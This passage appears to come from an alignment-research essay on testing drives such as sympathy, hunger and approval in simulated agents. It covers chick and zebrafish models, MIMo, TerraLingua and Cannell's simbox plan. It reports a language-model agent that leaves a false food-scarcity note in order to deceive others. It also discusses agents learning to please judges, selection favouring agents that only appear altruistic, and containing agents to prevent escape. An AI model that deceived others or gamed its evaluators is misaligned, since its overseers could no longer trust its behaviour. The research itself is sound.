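| Long horizons | Hours of continuous play | Short episodes, with repeated trials for AdA | Short episodes | About a minute, perhaps a few |
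| Rich state | Excellent | Good, with varied goals and rules | Good, with varied rules | Detailed pictures, nothing to read |
| Observing and intervening | Can read levels and issue commands; exact replay is hard | In-house only | Can copy and edit the whole state | Can add events by typing |
| Time for 400 runs of 10 million steps | About a year | Not public | About an hour | Over five years for one copy |

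Minecraft is the only one of the four that outsiders can use to test sympathy in three dimensions, but it is too slow for trying out many versions of a drive. An experimenter could first settle the drive's formula and weight in a grid world, then rebuild a few scenes in Minecraft. In one scene, a hungry player might be on the far side of a wall, with an armour stand wearing a player's head next to the agent. The agent could feed the player, offer bread to the armour stand, or turn its camera away from both.

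## What do simulators of infants and animals offer?

Simulators of infants and animals let an experimenter compare an agent with a real creature that grew up in similar conditions, and use the creature's measured behaviour as a target. For example, newborn chicks that have spent a week with one moving object later spend 88 per cent of their time beside it when the only alternative is a blank screen. If virtual chicks with a candidate drive spend only 60 per cent of their time beside the object, something is wrong with the drive, the learner or the simulation. In Crafter, experimenters can only compare agents with one another, because nobody knows how often an agent with a good thirst drive should drink.

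The agent starts as a newborn, with a body, senses and one or more drives but no experience. The experimenter raises it in a controlled setting, then gives it the same test as the animal. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, argue that both the upbringing and the test must match the animal's. If a network that has seen millions of photographs recognises an object and a chick does not, the reason may be the photographs rather than a better way of learning.

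### Imprinting in virtual chicks

Justin Wood's group at Indiana University works with chicks because they can walk on their first day and researchers can control everything the chicks see. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), the eggs incubate in darkness, and researchers in night-vision goggles carry each chick to a white plastic chamber, 66 by 42 centimetres, where two screens show it the only objects it will ever see. The researchers feed it grain because a heap of grain doesn't keep its shape as an object does.

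Newly hatched chicks imprint, forming a lasting attachment to something they see early in life. In Wood's original 2013 experiment, each chick lived for a week with a single object that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. Some later tests showed this object on one screen and nothing on the other. In the harder tests, the object usually appeared from a new angle, opposite an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour.

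Pak and colleagues copied the chambers in Unity, a video game engine, and raised 312 virtual chicks in them. Each chick saw through a camera, could move and turn, and learned for a million steps with curiosity as its only reward. A third had the ICM drive, a third had RND, and the rest had a "contrastive" drive that rewarded images unlike earlier ones. Matthews and colleagues also tried ICM and RND in Craftax. After training, Pak and colleagues froze the networks to stop the learning and ran the tests.

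| Subjects | Time beside the imprinted object |
|---|---|
| Real chicks | 88% |
| Virtual chicks, ICM | 67% |
| Virtual chicks, RND | 59% |
| Virtual chicks, contrastive | 50% |
| Chance | 50% |

All the real chicks imprinted, but only 37 per cent of the virtual ones did. The least attached real chick scored higher, at 72 per cent, than the average virtual chick with the best drive. The virtual chicks also varied far more than the real ones, although they all had the same learning algorithms and surroundings.

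The gap was wider when the object appeared from new angles, with 87 per cent of real chicks recognising it compared with 5 per cent of virtual ones. Another 21 per cent of the virtual chicks reliably chose the wrong object because they had become attached to a pattern of pixels instead of an object, and the wrong one looked more like the picture they had grown up with. A sympathy drive could fail in the same way if the agent learned to care about its partner's face from the front and the partner then turned its head.

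Pak and colleagues note that similar visual networks have learned to recognise objects from new angles in these chambers, so the network's design is probably not the whole problem. Curiosity may be the wrong drive. An experimenter could replace it with a reward for staying near the first large moving thing the chick sees, then check whether all the virtual chicks imprint and whether they average 88 per cent. An ordinary game has no comparable figures for judging whether a drive is too weak, too strong or too unreliable.

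### Can curiosity make an animal social?

In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, the same group (Lee, Wood and Wood, 2021) raised several birdlike agents together in a plain white room. The agents received a curiosity reward, minus a small penalty for moving. They first spread out to explore, then sought one another out and formed groups, probably because the other agents were the least predictable things in the room.

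McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023), in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, compared virtual fish with real zebrafish. Zebrafish raised among companions with one type of colouring later prefer that type, whatever their own colouring. McGraw and colleagues raised four orange virtual fish in one tank and four blue ones in another, with ICM as their only drive. After a million steps, the researchers froze the fish's networks and gave each fish a choice between two shoals of eleven, one in the familiar colour and one in the other.

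On average, the fish spent 85.9 per cent of their time near the familiar colour. When the researchers put all eight into one tank, they separated by colour. McGraw and colleagues conclude that evolution may not have needed to supply a specific social drive, because curiosity and early company are enough. AGI developers will probably include curiosity anyway, so they might get some social attachment without adding a specific drive for it.

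But the average makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Five of the eight fish spent over 90 per cent of their time with the familiar colour, while the other three spent only 55 to 63 per cent. The fish also grew up in two shared tanks, so their experiences were not independent. And there were no fish with a different drive for comparison.

It is also puzzling that a drive for surprise would make fish prefer familiar company. During training, the other fish keep doing unexpected things, so a curious fish learns to approach them. The researchers then switch off learning, and the habit stays. McGraw and colleagues say that if learning continued, the fish would keep seeking the unpredictable and probably would not prefer their own group.

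An experiment in *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) supports this. Two agents with only a curiosity drive learned for 2,000 episodes in a world where they could interact with each other or with other things. Around episode 200, they briefly showed a strong preference for each other, but it was gone by the end. Whether curiosity seems to make these agents social therefore depends on when an experimenter stops their learning.

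Real animals have limited periods for some kinds of learning. Chicks, for example, stop learning about their imprinted object after a few days but go on learning about everything else, whereas the virtual animals stop learning altogether. A better imitation would freeze only the preference and use it as a reward while the agent continued to learn, much as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner froze their model of a caregiver's approval. The experimenter could then move the food away from the familiar shoal and see how long the attachment lasted.

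The virtual fish's liking for company isn't evidence of sympathy, either, because the fish never go hungry or get hurt, and the tests measure only how close they stay to one another. A drive can also match an animal's perfectly and still be a bad one to give an AGI. Zebrafish normally favour their own colour, but few people would want that bias in a machine that made decisions about humans.

### A zebrafish that gives up

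Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can record activity across almost the whole brain while a fish behaves. In *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) judged drives against these recordings as well as behaviour.

Their test came from a 2019 experiment by Mu and colleagues. A zebrafish normally swims against a current to hold its place. The researchers fixed a fish's head and showed it moving stripes, which created the illusion that it was drifting backwards. When swimming had no effect on the stripes, the fish struggled for a while, gave up, and later tried again. During the struggle, some of its neurons signalled that swimming had failed. Astrocytes, which are non-neuronal brain cells, accumulated these signals until they triggered other neurons that stopped the swimming.

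Keller and colleagues gave a virtual fish a drive that they call 3M-Progress. The fish first lives in an ordinary stream, where it learns how swimming changes what it sees. The researchers freeze this model as a memory of normal life. In the test, the fish learns a second model of its new situation, and the drive compares the two:

mismatch ε = KL[ old model's prediction ‖ new model's prediction ]

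reward = | running average of ε − current ε |

While the fish struggles, the old model predicts that swimming will move the stripes and the new one predicts that it won't, so the mismatch is large. The mismatch is small while the fish rests, because both models predict the same backward drift.

Suppose the mismatch is 1 during struggling and 0 during rest, and the running average moves 1 per cent of the way towards the current value at each step. A fish that begins to struggle after a long rest earns nearly 1 per step. After 69 steps the average has risen to 0.5, and from then on the fish would earn more by resting. During a long rest the average falls, and struggling becomes more rewarding again. (Taken literally, the published formula and settings give the newest mismatch 99 per cent of the weight instead of 1 per cent, but Keller and colleagues describe a slow accumulator like the fish's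 astrocytes.)

The experiments compared 3M-Progress with four kinds of curiosity: ICM, RND, disagreement among several learned models, and improvement in prediction. Fish with the four curiosity drives tried various strategies for a time, then settled into either constant swimming or complete passivity. Only 3M-Progress produced stable cycles of struggling and resting, which appeared within 10 million steps.

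For the brain comparison, Keller and colleagues matched each recorded neuron or astrocyte with the unit in the virtual fish's network whose activity resembled it most. They looked at the moments around each change between swimming and rest. The network with 3M-Progress captured nearly all the explainable variation, given how much real fish differ from one another. It did better than both the curiosity drives and controls such as a drive to save energy.

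The match with brain activity is useful because two drives can produce the same behaviour for different reasons. But average activity around a single event is often a simple rise or fall, and choosing the best of many units for each cell makes a good match easier to find. The controls' lower scores suggest that these factors don't fully explain the match.

The bigger problem is that the researchers had this behaviour in mind when they designed the drive. While the fish was learning its first model, they used a reward that made it rest whenever it regained its position. They also penalised effort in every experiment. The results show that 3M-Progress can reproduce giving up. A more convincing test would put the unchanged fish into a different experiment that researchers have already run on real zebrafish.

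### Animal tests and bodily needs

Animal-AI has 900 tests based on experiments in animal cognition, but it does not copy an animal's upbringing. It is a three-dimensional arena built in Unity for a 2019 competition. The agent earns points by reaching coloured balls that stand for food, and it has to avoid dangerous red areas. In some tests it must go around a barrier or choose the larger of two rewards. In others, food rolls behind a wall, and the agent has to look for it there.

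Because these tests reward the agent for getting food, they measure its abilities rather than its drives. They would be most useful for checking abilities, such as whether an agent that ignores a hungry partner behind a wall understands that hidden things still exist.

For bodily drives, the agent's needs matter more than the puzzle it has to solve. Interoception is the sensing of one's own internal state. In *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023) trace the idea of building it into machines to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who defined survival as keeping certain "essential variables" within limits. They recommend that designers give the internal variables their own rules of change, restrict how the outside world can affect them, and calculate the reward from them. Cold air, for example, should lower an agent's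 body temperature only through its skin.

EVAAA (Essential Variables in Autonomous and Adaptive Agents), a platform that members of the same group released in 2025, puts this into practice in a three-dimensional world. The agent has to manage food, water, body temperature and physical damage, and its reward comes from changes in these variables. It can see, smell and feel temperature. It trains in worlds of increasing difficulty, then faces new test scenes.

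An agent with several needs allows a better test of hunger than an agent with only one. Suppose food lies to the agent's left and a warm place to its right. The experimenter can start the agent hungry but warm, then fed but cold, and see whether its choice changes. If it goes left both times, it has probably learned a fixed route, or its hunger drive is too strong.

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews this line of work and proposes four measurable requirements. An agent should track its internal state, keep its variables within bounds when conditions change, explore more or less as its uncertainty changes, and adjust its goals to its needs. An experimenter could halve the food supply to test whether the agent keeps its variables within bounds, and use the choice between food and warmth to test whether it adjusts its goals to its needs.

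Candia-Rivera's reward is the task reward minus a weighted penalty for bodily imbalance. The review suggests that this may stop success at the task from making up for a serious bodily problem. However, a large enough task reward would still outweigh the penalty for starving. Preventing that while keeping the task reward would require a penalty that grows without limit as the agent nears death.

Bodily state can also affect how randomly the agent acts. In Candia-Rivera's version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's expected value and τ, the "temperature", depends on the agent's condition. If two actions have values of 2 and 1, an agent with τ = 1 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. At τ = 0.25 this rises to 98 per cent, and at τ = 4 it falls to 56 per cent. Hunger could make an agent cautious or reckless without changing what it values,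 so the experimenter should hold τ fixed when testing the reward.

### An infant's body

MIMo, the Multi-Modal Infant Model, is a virtual infant that runs in the physics simulator MuJoCo. *MIMo* (2023) describes the original version, which had the body of an average 18-month-old. It had two eyes, touch sensors all over its skin, and senses of balance and joint position. In demonstrations, it learned to reach for an object, stand up, touch parts of its own body and catch a falling ball.

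*MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model* (López, Lenz and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version of MIMo, a simulated infant that can be set to any age from birth to 24 months. Its height, weight and head size closely follow figures from the World Health Organization, and its limbs get stronger as they grow. Its vision is blurry at birth and sharpens with age. The experimenter can also delay its sensory signals to imitate slow nerves. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, MIMo still learned to reach for a target, but it took longer and its movements were shaky.

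The same drive, with no change to its code, could lead to different behaviour at different ages. A curiosity drive based on vision would give a newborn MIMo little reward for looking at a distant toy that it sees only as a blur. Looking at its own hand, which is close and moves, might be more rewarding. A few months later, looking at the toy could be more rewarding than looking at the hand.

The mind can also change while the drive stays the same. In *Computational models of the emergence of self-exploration in 2-month-old infants*, Spisak, Benad and colleagues (2025) modelled a 1999 experiment by Rochat and Striano on how young infants explore the effects of their own actions. They compared seven possible reasons why this exploration emerges, including a preference for novelty, muscle strength, fatigue and memory. Memory growth was a key factor in both of their models. If an agent with a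 curiosity drive doesn't explore, it may need a better memory rather than a stronger drive.

### What intrinsic rewards produced in BabyBench

BabyBench was a 2025 competition in which entrants had to get MIMo to touch its own body and watch its own hands, as young infants do. The environments supplied no reward, so entrants had to write their own, and the judges considered whether the learning was plausible for an infant. ICDL, the conference that hosted the competition, lists the winners as Lucas Yang, Daniela Corbetta and Lorenzo Jamone (*Awards and Challenges*, 2025).

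Another agent built in BabyBench shows how hard it is to judge such rewards. *Baby Sophia* (Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2025) reduced MIMo's 17,175 touch readings to 68 body regions and rewarded the agent for touching new ones. The agent earned 5 points the first time it ever touched a region and 1 point the first time it touched a region in an episode. Repeated touches earned less and less, and after about ten the reward became a penalty. The agent also earned bonuses for reaching a region with a particular hand, covering many regions and using both hands about equally.

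Baby Sophia learned to touch 32 of the 34 body parts in the evaluation after training for 4 million steps from one starting pose and 4 million from random poses. With the same total training, agents that always started in one pose learned to touch 26 parts, and those that always started in random poses learned to touch 24.

The agent learned the second behaviour less well. It earned 0.5 points per step when both eyes saw one hand, and 2 points when both eyes saw both hands. It learned to hold its left hand in front of its face, where each eye saw it at least 98 per cent of the time. Its right hand was almost never in view, although raising that hand too would have earned it four times as much.

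The reward for seeing hands and the bonus for using both hands to touch the body are direct rewards for the competition's target behaviour. They are closer to task rewards than to an infant's curiosity, though Zarifis and colleagues present these results as the product of curiosity alone.

Comparing an agent with real infants is a better test than counting the body parts it touches. Infants tend to touch the face first, then the trunk, and later the legs and feet. They begin watching their hands at two or three months and do it less from about four months, as they start reaching for objects. Baby Sophia's reward for seeing a hand stays the same however familiar the hand becomes, so the agent's incentive to watch its hands never fades. A month-by-month comparison with infants would reveal this fixation, whereas a score for hand-watching would count it as a success.

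*BabyBench* (López, Marcel and colleagues, 2025) lists over 30 behaviours and 20 scenes for a wider benchmark. *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids* (2026) describes a way to make MIMo repeat a real infant's recorded movements and log what it sees and feels. An experimenter could compare those records with the experiences an agent seeks out.

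### A caregiver who doesn't respond

Until recently, MIMo had no simulated caregiver. Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026), in *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver*, added a virtual woman whose movements were recorded from an actor in a motion-capture suit as she held, rocked and stroked a newborn-sized doll. The simulator replays eight of these scenes, each up to 40 seconds long, with MIMo in place of the doll.

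The software labels every touch on MIMo's skin as coming from MIMo itself, the caregiver or something else. To check the results, the researchers covered the actor in paint and saw where it rubbed off on the doll. The simulation reproduced most of the touched areas but missed contact with the head.

These labels would make it easy to write a drive for being held, since the reward code could count touches from the caregiver. But the infant would learn nothing from this drive, because the caregiver repeats the same movements whether MIMo reaches for her or pushes her away, so no action brings more holding. Vaculinova and Hoffmann's infant is also passive. They suggest simulating an infant and caregiver who respond to each other as future work.

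A responsive caregiver would come when the infant called and might stop playing when it pulled her hair. She would also need wants of her own, so that the infant could learn to please or comfort her. MIMo could communicate with its facial expressions, but hearing and pain were still in development when its second version came out. Without hearing, it can't learn from a caregiver's voice that somebody in the next room is sad. None of the platforms in this section teaches its newborns language, through which human children learn about most of the people they never see.

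### How long is a childhood?

MIMo's simulation advances in steps of 5 milliseconds, so two years of life would take about 12.6 billion steps. Baby Sophia's self-touch training lasted 8 million steps. Even if each training step covered ten simulation steps, the agent had less than five days of experience.

An experimenter simulating a childhood could skip sleep and long periods when nothing happens, but the experiences have to build on one another. MIMo's age is set when an experiment begins, so to raise it from birth, the experimenter would have to stop at intervals, save what the agent has learned and load it into an older body. They could then switch off an early drive, such as the one for being held, and see whether the older agent still valued its caregiver.

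The table compares the platforms on the six requirements. The estimate for MIMo assumes that one copy runs at real-time speed, but MIMo runs faster than that.

| Requirement | MIMo | Wood's chambers | Virtual zebrafish | Animal-AI | EVAAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom reward | Easy | Easy | Possible, with new code | Easy | Bodily reward built in |
| Partners with needs | A replayed caregiver | Companions without needs | None | None | None |
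| Long horizons | Years in principle, days in practice | Episodes of 1,000 steps | Enough for repeated giving up | Short tests | Continuous survival |
| Rich state | Detailed touch and vision, no hunger | Deliberately very simple | Simple | Varied puzzles | Four bodily variables in a varied world |
| Observing and intervening | Can read and change the body and its surroundings | Full control of upbringing | Full control, plus brain data to compare | Can design new tests | Can set and track bodily variables |
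| Speed | Under 8 months for 400 runs of 10 million steps | 312 chicks raised for 1 million steps each | About 10 million steps per fish | Several copies can run at once | Several copies can run at once |

Wood's chambers and EVAAA both run in Unity, so combining them should be feasible. Researchers could give a virtual chick a hunger drive and an imprinting drive, then put its food at one end of the chamber and its imprinted object at the other. They could run the same test on real chicks and measure how hungry a chick has to be before it leaves the object for the food.

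## Would a world built for the purpose be a better test?

An experimenter who borrows a game has to work around its designers' choices. Melting Pot's Daycare gives the parent a selfish reason to feed the child, Craftax-Coop displays every request at all times, and a healthy Minecraft player who stands still never gets hungry. A purpose-built world can leave out such features and include the situations in which a drive is most likely to fail. Yoshida and Man's row of five squares is one example. Other proposals range from slightly larger grids to simulated civilisations. The small worlds look more useful so far, because the experimenter can say in advance what each result would mean.

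### Aintelope's plan

In 2022, Byrnes published a list of open problems and gave his top rating, five stars, to working out how human social instincts arise. That June, three members of Hamburg's effective altruism group started work on the problem in a project they called aintelope. They were a data scientist, a Python developer with a background in games, and a software engineer. By August they had a toy world, a simple learning agent based on Byrnes's framework, and a list of more than 60 candidate instincts. They built the world on PettingZoo, a Python library for environments with several agents, and kept the code private because they thought it might have a large impact.

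They planned to show four things:

1. A fairly simple set of instincts can shape complex behaviour in a single agent.
2. Agents with instincts need much less training than agents without them.
3. The simulation also works with groups of agents.
4. A few instincts are enough to produce prosocial behaviour.

The founders hoped the agents would end up behaving as if they valued altruism or honesty. They also wanted to succeed or fail quickly, because in this field it is easy to build a big theory and never test it.

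The second step is hard to test. An agent with no instincts and no other reward has nothing to learn from, so the agents with instincts and those without need a shared task, such as surviving for 1,000 steps. If the agents with instincts manage this after 2 million training steps and the others need 5 million, the instincts may have helped only because they supplied more frequent rewards. A third group could test this by receiving equally frequent rewards for something irrelevant, such as touching blue squares.

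Sixty instincts also make many combinations. Testing each instinct alone, every pair, and an agent with none takes 1,831 versions of the agent. At 20 runs per version and 10 million steps per run, that comes to 366 billion steps, or six weeks at 100,000 steps per second. Even if no instinct had any effect, about 90 of the 1,830 comparisons with the plain agent would pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold by chance. The experimenter needs either a theory to pick out a few promising combinations or a second round of runs to confirm the apparent successes.

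To test honesty, the world also has to let the agent lie and benefit from lying. If an agent can send only true messages, its honesty is not evidence about its drives. In a better test, only the agent would know where a food patch is, a hungry partner would ask for its location, and the patch would hold too little food for both.

### Eight small tests of balance and sharing

Joel Pyykkö, who helped compile the list of instincts, later worked with Roland Pihlakas on *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024), a set of gridworld benchmarks with eight main environments built around needs and resources. Some test whether an agent stops eating when it has had enough, or whether it neglects one need while looking after another. Others test whether agents leave some of a shared resource for their neighbours.

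The benchmarks distinguish biological needs, which have a healthy level, from goals such as wealth, which have no natural limit but bring diminishing returns. A drive for each would need a different formula. With a reward of ln(1 + gold), for example, an agent's first 10 pieces of gold add 2.4, while 10 more on top of 100 add only 0.09. A rich agent therefore has little reason to keep collecting gold while its partner starves.

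The way the reward combines several needs also affects what an agent learns. Suppose one agent is 8 units short of food and has plenty of water, while another is 4 units short of each. If the reward adds up the absolute distances, both agents have a total of 8. If it squares the distances first, the totals are 64 and 32, so an agent learns to keep its needs in balance.

In a test of this kind, the experimenter should keep the score separate from the agent's reward. An agent that trains on the absolute distances may score badly for balance because it is maximizing its reward as defined. That would be useful to know before using the same formula in a larger world, where an unbalanced diet could have many other causes.

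### Societies of language models

The other agents in grid worlds are simple, and language models seem to offer a quick way to get more complex ones. In Project Sid (2024), the company Altera put between 10 and more than 1,000 language-model agents into Minecraft. The agents took on specialised roles, followed and changed collective rules, and spread a religion. Testing a drive for approval would require a social world about this rich.

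*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a world with more bodily pressure. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, each controlled by a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. An agent starts with 50 units of energy, uses some at every step, and dies when it runs out or reaches 100 steps of age. It can give energy to a neighbour or steal energy from one, reproduce, send messages, and leave written notes that remain after it dies.

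The researchers tried three levels of motivation by changing the agents' instructions. Each row in the table averages five runs of up to 3,000 steps:

| Instructions beyond the rules of the world | How long the population lasted | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,590 steps | 2.3 |
| Minimal guidance | 1,671 steps | 5.3 |
| Encouragement to be creative and innovative | 108 steps | 9.6 |

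The creative agents wrote a lot, neglected to look for food and hardly reproduced, so their populations lasted about one lifetime. The instructions clearly had a large effect. The three rows could easily be read as three innate drives, with creativity as one that was too strong.

However, none of these agents had a reward function. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, and an agent carried information forward only through a short written memory and the notes around it. We can write the difference from a reinforcement learner like this:

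language-model agent: action = f(fixed weights, instructions, memory, observation)

reinforcement learner: action = f(weights shaped by past reward, observation)

A hunger drive has no effect on a newborn learner's first action, because no reward has yet changed its weights. A language model told to be creative can act differently from its first action, because training has already taught it what "creative" means.

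The agents without any motivating instructions show the problem most clearly. Their populations lasted about 16 lifetimes on average, although nobody had told them to want food or children. The model had presumably learned from human text what creatures with falling energy tend to do. Deleting a line from the instructions doesn't remove the motives that came with the model, so an experimenter can't switch the drive off.

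Sympathy has the same problem, because altruistic acts such as giving away energy appeared in every condition and often outnumbered purely selfish ones. The researchers link this to the training that makes chatbots cooperative, which they had tried to counteract by giving the agents extra personality traits for honesty and dominance. If an experimenter added "care about your neighbours" to the instructions and the agents shared a lot, a control group without that instruction would probably share too.

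An instruction also avoids the symbol grounding problem, which is the hardest part of designing a social drive. A language model already connects the word "hungry" to the right concept, so the designer can just write the word. Success with an instruction is therefore weak evidence that a reward function could pick out the same concept in an agent that learned everything from scratch.

An experimenter could go further and train the language model with a sympathy reward. This would test a reward function, but only on an agent that already had many human-like motives. The result might be useful to people who build chatbots, but it would not show what the same reward does to a newborn.

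### Can a language model be the partner?

The motives that make language models poor subjects are less of a problem when the models are only the subject's partners. The experimenter could put a reinforcement learner with a sympathy drive among several language-model agents and study only the learner. The simulator would still store each agent's energy as a number, so the experimenter could check which agents were really hungry.

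In *TerraLingua*, the agents sometimes reacted to how others treated them. After one agent repeatedly stole energy from another, the victim took some back and warned that it would defend itself. The thief moved north to avoid further conflict, and the victim kept watching it. Another agent left a note falsely warning that food was scarce in the south, and wrote in its private reasoning that it hoped to keep the others away. Partners like these could be used to test whether a drive for approval makes an agent behave better, and whether sympathy leaves it open to exploitation.

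The personality traits would help with the problem of unfamiliar partners. Each trait is a number from −1 to 1, so the learner could grow up among agreeable partners and later meet domineering ones. The experimenter should check that the numbers change what the partners do, because the model may stay cooperative even when instructed to be unpleasant. If partners always forgave theft and handed over food on request, the learner would have nothing to fear from them and no reason to forage.

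The other difficulty is computing time. Suppose the learner trains for 10 million steps with five language-model partners, and the computer can produce 100 partner decisions per second. One run would take nearly six days, and 400 runs would take more than six years. It makes more sense to train the learner with simple partners and use the language models only for the test. Twenty trained learners could each play 100 episodes of 1,000 steps with five such partners in about 28 hours.

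The learner wouldn't understand the partners' messages, either. The experimenter could translate them into a few fixed signals, such as a cry for food or a warning. A small network could also learn to imitate the language models' behaviour and then serve as a faster partner during training.

### Cannell's simboxes

Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about AI and the brain, wants to raise the learners themselves to human level in purpose-built worlds. He sets out the plan in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). The worlds would range from text games to rich simulations, and the agents would know nothing beyond the world they lived in. Researchers would test many designs in small societies, keep the most altruistic ones, and repeat this with more capable agents. He compares this to testing cars and nuclear weapons in simulation first,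 as engineers do.

Cannell defines alignment as the degree to which one agent moves the world in the direction others would choose. He suggests thinking of it as something like a sum of dot products. As a very simplified example, suppose a villager values each unit of food at +3 and each unit of wall at −1. An agent that adds 2 units of food and 1 unit of wall scores 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. An agent that removes 1 unit of food and adds 2 units of wall scores −5.

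Nobody can write down a whole person's values in this way, so the plan relies on human judges. World designers would steer an agent into situations where its choice matters a lot to others. Random panels of people would then rate what it did, and narrow AI systems would learn to predict the ratings so the researchers could score many more cases. The judges could also inspect an agent's thoughts, including any inner monologue.

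The agents would never receive these scores or know that anyone was judging them, so they couldn't learn to please their raters as a chatbot in training can. *TerraLingua* similarly has a second language model label the agents' behaviour afterwards, and the agents never see the labels.

Cannell also wants worlds in which the agents don't believe in a judge who rewards good conduct. If an agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a god will give it a reward of 1,000 for sharing, sharing has an expected value of 10, so the agent will give up 5 units of food even if it has no sympathy. This is the buried-food problem again, except that the imagined observer is always present. An experimenter who gives the agents a culture therefore has to check what that culture teaches them about being watched.

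Cannell expects altruism scores to go up and down as an agent grows. In his design, a young agent first seeks power over its own future, because this helps it learn, and concern for others has to catch up. He points out that very altruistic adults may once have been selfish children. A test at one age could therefore reject a good design or accept one whose altruism was about to fade, so the researchers would need to test each design throughout development.

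At the end of the largest worlds, one agent would gain magical powers. It could either give up its own life to revive and empower all the others, or rule forever to their detriment. Magic would stand in for advanced technology, so the agents would not have to learn about computers. Cannell accepts that a well-meaning agent might conquer its world to stop a worse one from doing so. He cares about how it then uses its power.

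A single such choice is weak evidence, because an agent could make the sacrifice and still be careless about ordinary harm. Cannell's second measure would show more. At the end, researchers would copy the losing agents out of the simulation and ask which winner's world they would prefer to live in. He likens this to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a rule from economics that makes each participant pay for its effect on everyone else.

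The sum of those effects could still conceal serious harm to one agent. Suppose three agents would each value a world at 5 without the winner's decision, and at 6, 7 and 2 with it. Both totals are 15, so the net effect is zero, even though the third agent's value is more than half lower. The researchers should look at each agent's result as well as the total.

### Clones and missing worlds

Human-level agents would need a lot of computing power. Cannell estimated in 2022 that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors might run 100 to 1,000 of them at once, but only if they shared most of their skills, concepts and memories. He also proposed running several copies of a world in parallel, branching the useful ones and stopping the others. Branching would let an experimenter replay a decision with one detail changed.

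Shared minds make the number of agents misleading, though. If n agents' results have a correlation of ρ with each other, they provide about as much information as this many independent agents:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 100 near-copies with a correlation of 0.9 all help one another, that counts as about 1.1 independent observations. The agents are also very familiar with one another, so their cooperation may break down among strangers, as it did when DeepMind's reward-sharing agents met unfamiliar bots in Commons Harvest.

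Stopping unproductive worlds could also distort the results. Cannell suggests removing worlds with no living observers, since nothing more will happen in them. But everyone may have died because the most powerful agent let them starve. Suppose 30 of 100 worlds die out this way, and judges approve of the strongest agent in 63 of the remaining 70. The success rate is 90 per cent if the researchers exclude the dead worlds and 63 per cent if they count them.

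The population would also have to be large enough to include at least two groups. A single village might reveal that an agent cares about nobody, but not that it cares only about its own group. Simple scripted characters could fill out the second group with little computation, but the agent might then learn, correctly, that the outsiders are not much like the people it knows, which would spoil the test.

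### What would a good score prove?

Byrnes's *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022) strongly supports simbox testing. He wants researchers to start building the software now, plan the tests in detail, and make testing a normal part of the field's culture. But he sees the tests mainly as "an extra layer of protection" on top of other reasons to expect a design to be safe.

Byrnes's reason is that researchers can use a simulation in two ways. They may have a theory of why a design should produce good motives and use the simulation to check it, or they may have no such theory and keep adjusting the design until the agents behave well. Byrnes considers the first use good and the second problematic, with many possibilities in between. He counts Cannell's own plan as partly guided by theory, because Cannell has specific ideas about how altruism would arise and how it could fail.

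Cannell replied that a theory would be ideal, but that people usually have to settle for tinkering. Deep learning advanced mainly by trial and error, and much of the theory came later. This fairly describes progress in image recognition. But researchers can see an image classifier's mistakes on new photographs and try again, while they might not get a second try with a powerful AGI.

Another reason to want a theory is that a design that passes a test is more likely to be good if the theory already favoured it. Suppose 5 of 1,000 candidate designs would make an agent truly altruistic, and a simulated test passes 90 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the others, which is very accurate for a test of motives. On average, 4.5 good designs and about 10 bad ones would pass, so a design that passes has less than a one-in-three chance of being good. If a theory had already raised the chance for one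 particular design to 50 per cent, passing the same test would raise it to about 99 per cent.

Hiding the scores keeps agents from learning to please the judges, but selecting the designs that pleased the judges brings back some of the same problem. Over many rounds, selection favours any design whose agents look altruistic to the judges, whatever those agents want. The researchers could reduce the problem by keeping some worlds and judges out of the selection process and using them only once, at the end.

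### Agents that don't know what a computer is

Byrnes's main objection is that the simulation would differ too much from reality. To keep the agents from escaping, Cannell would raise them without concepts such as computation or simulation. Byrnes thinks this is a good way to contain the agents but a terrible way to predict what they would do in a world full of computers. A training procedure that produces kind agents in the simulation might produce dangerous ones outside it.

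Suppose an agent grows up in a simulated world where every person has a body and a face, and it learns to care about people. Outside the simulation, it meets recordings, chatbots and people it knows only through text, so its concept of a person has to cover new cases. It might treat a distant human as just another text file, or worry about the feelings of a chatbot. Nothing it did in the simulation would show how it would handle these cases.

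Cannell answers by comparing people born in the year 0 with people born in 2000. He considers this change "fairly inconsequential for human alignment", and says that any useful method should cope with changes that mild or milder. He would also give the agents stand-ins for technological concepts where a test needed them. More generally, he argues that intelligence and altruism don't depend on physical details, so a simulation of them can be much less exact than one of a nuclear weapon.

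The comparison is good evidence that innate drives can survive a big change in knowledge. Parents love their children in both periods, and learning about computers or evolution does not usually stop them. The comparison is also apt because each generation grows up with the same drives in a new world, as a new agent of a tested design would.

But people's treatment of others has changed greatly over those 2,000 years. A respectable Roman could own slaves and enjoy watching people die in an arena. If the drives stayed the same, the surrounding culture determined whom they applied to, which a designer would need to predict. Both groups also lived among people about as strong and clever as themselves, whereas a powerful AGI would not. The example therefore supports Cannell more on knowledge than on power.

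How the researchers leave the simulation matters too. Byrnes has listed several possibilities, each of which leaves something untested:

| After an agent has grown up well in the simulation | What remains untested |
|---|---|
| Raise a new agent of the same design in the real world | Whether a different childhood produces the same motives |
| Tell the grown agent the truth and let it out | Whether its motives survive the discovery |
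| Raise a new agent that always knows about the simulation, then let it out | Whether it behaved well because it expected people to be watching |

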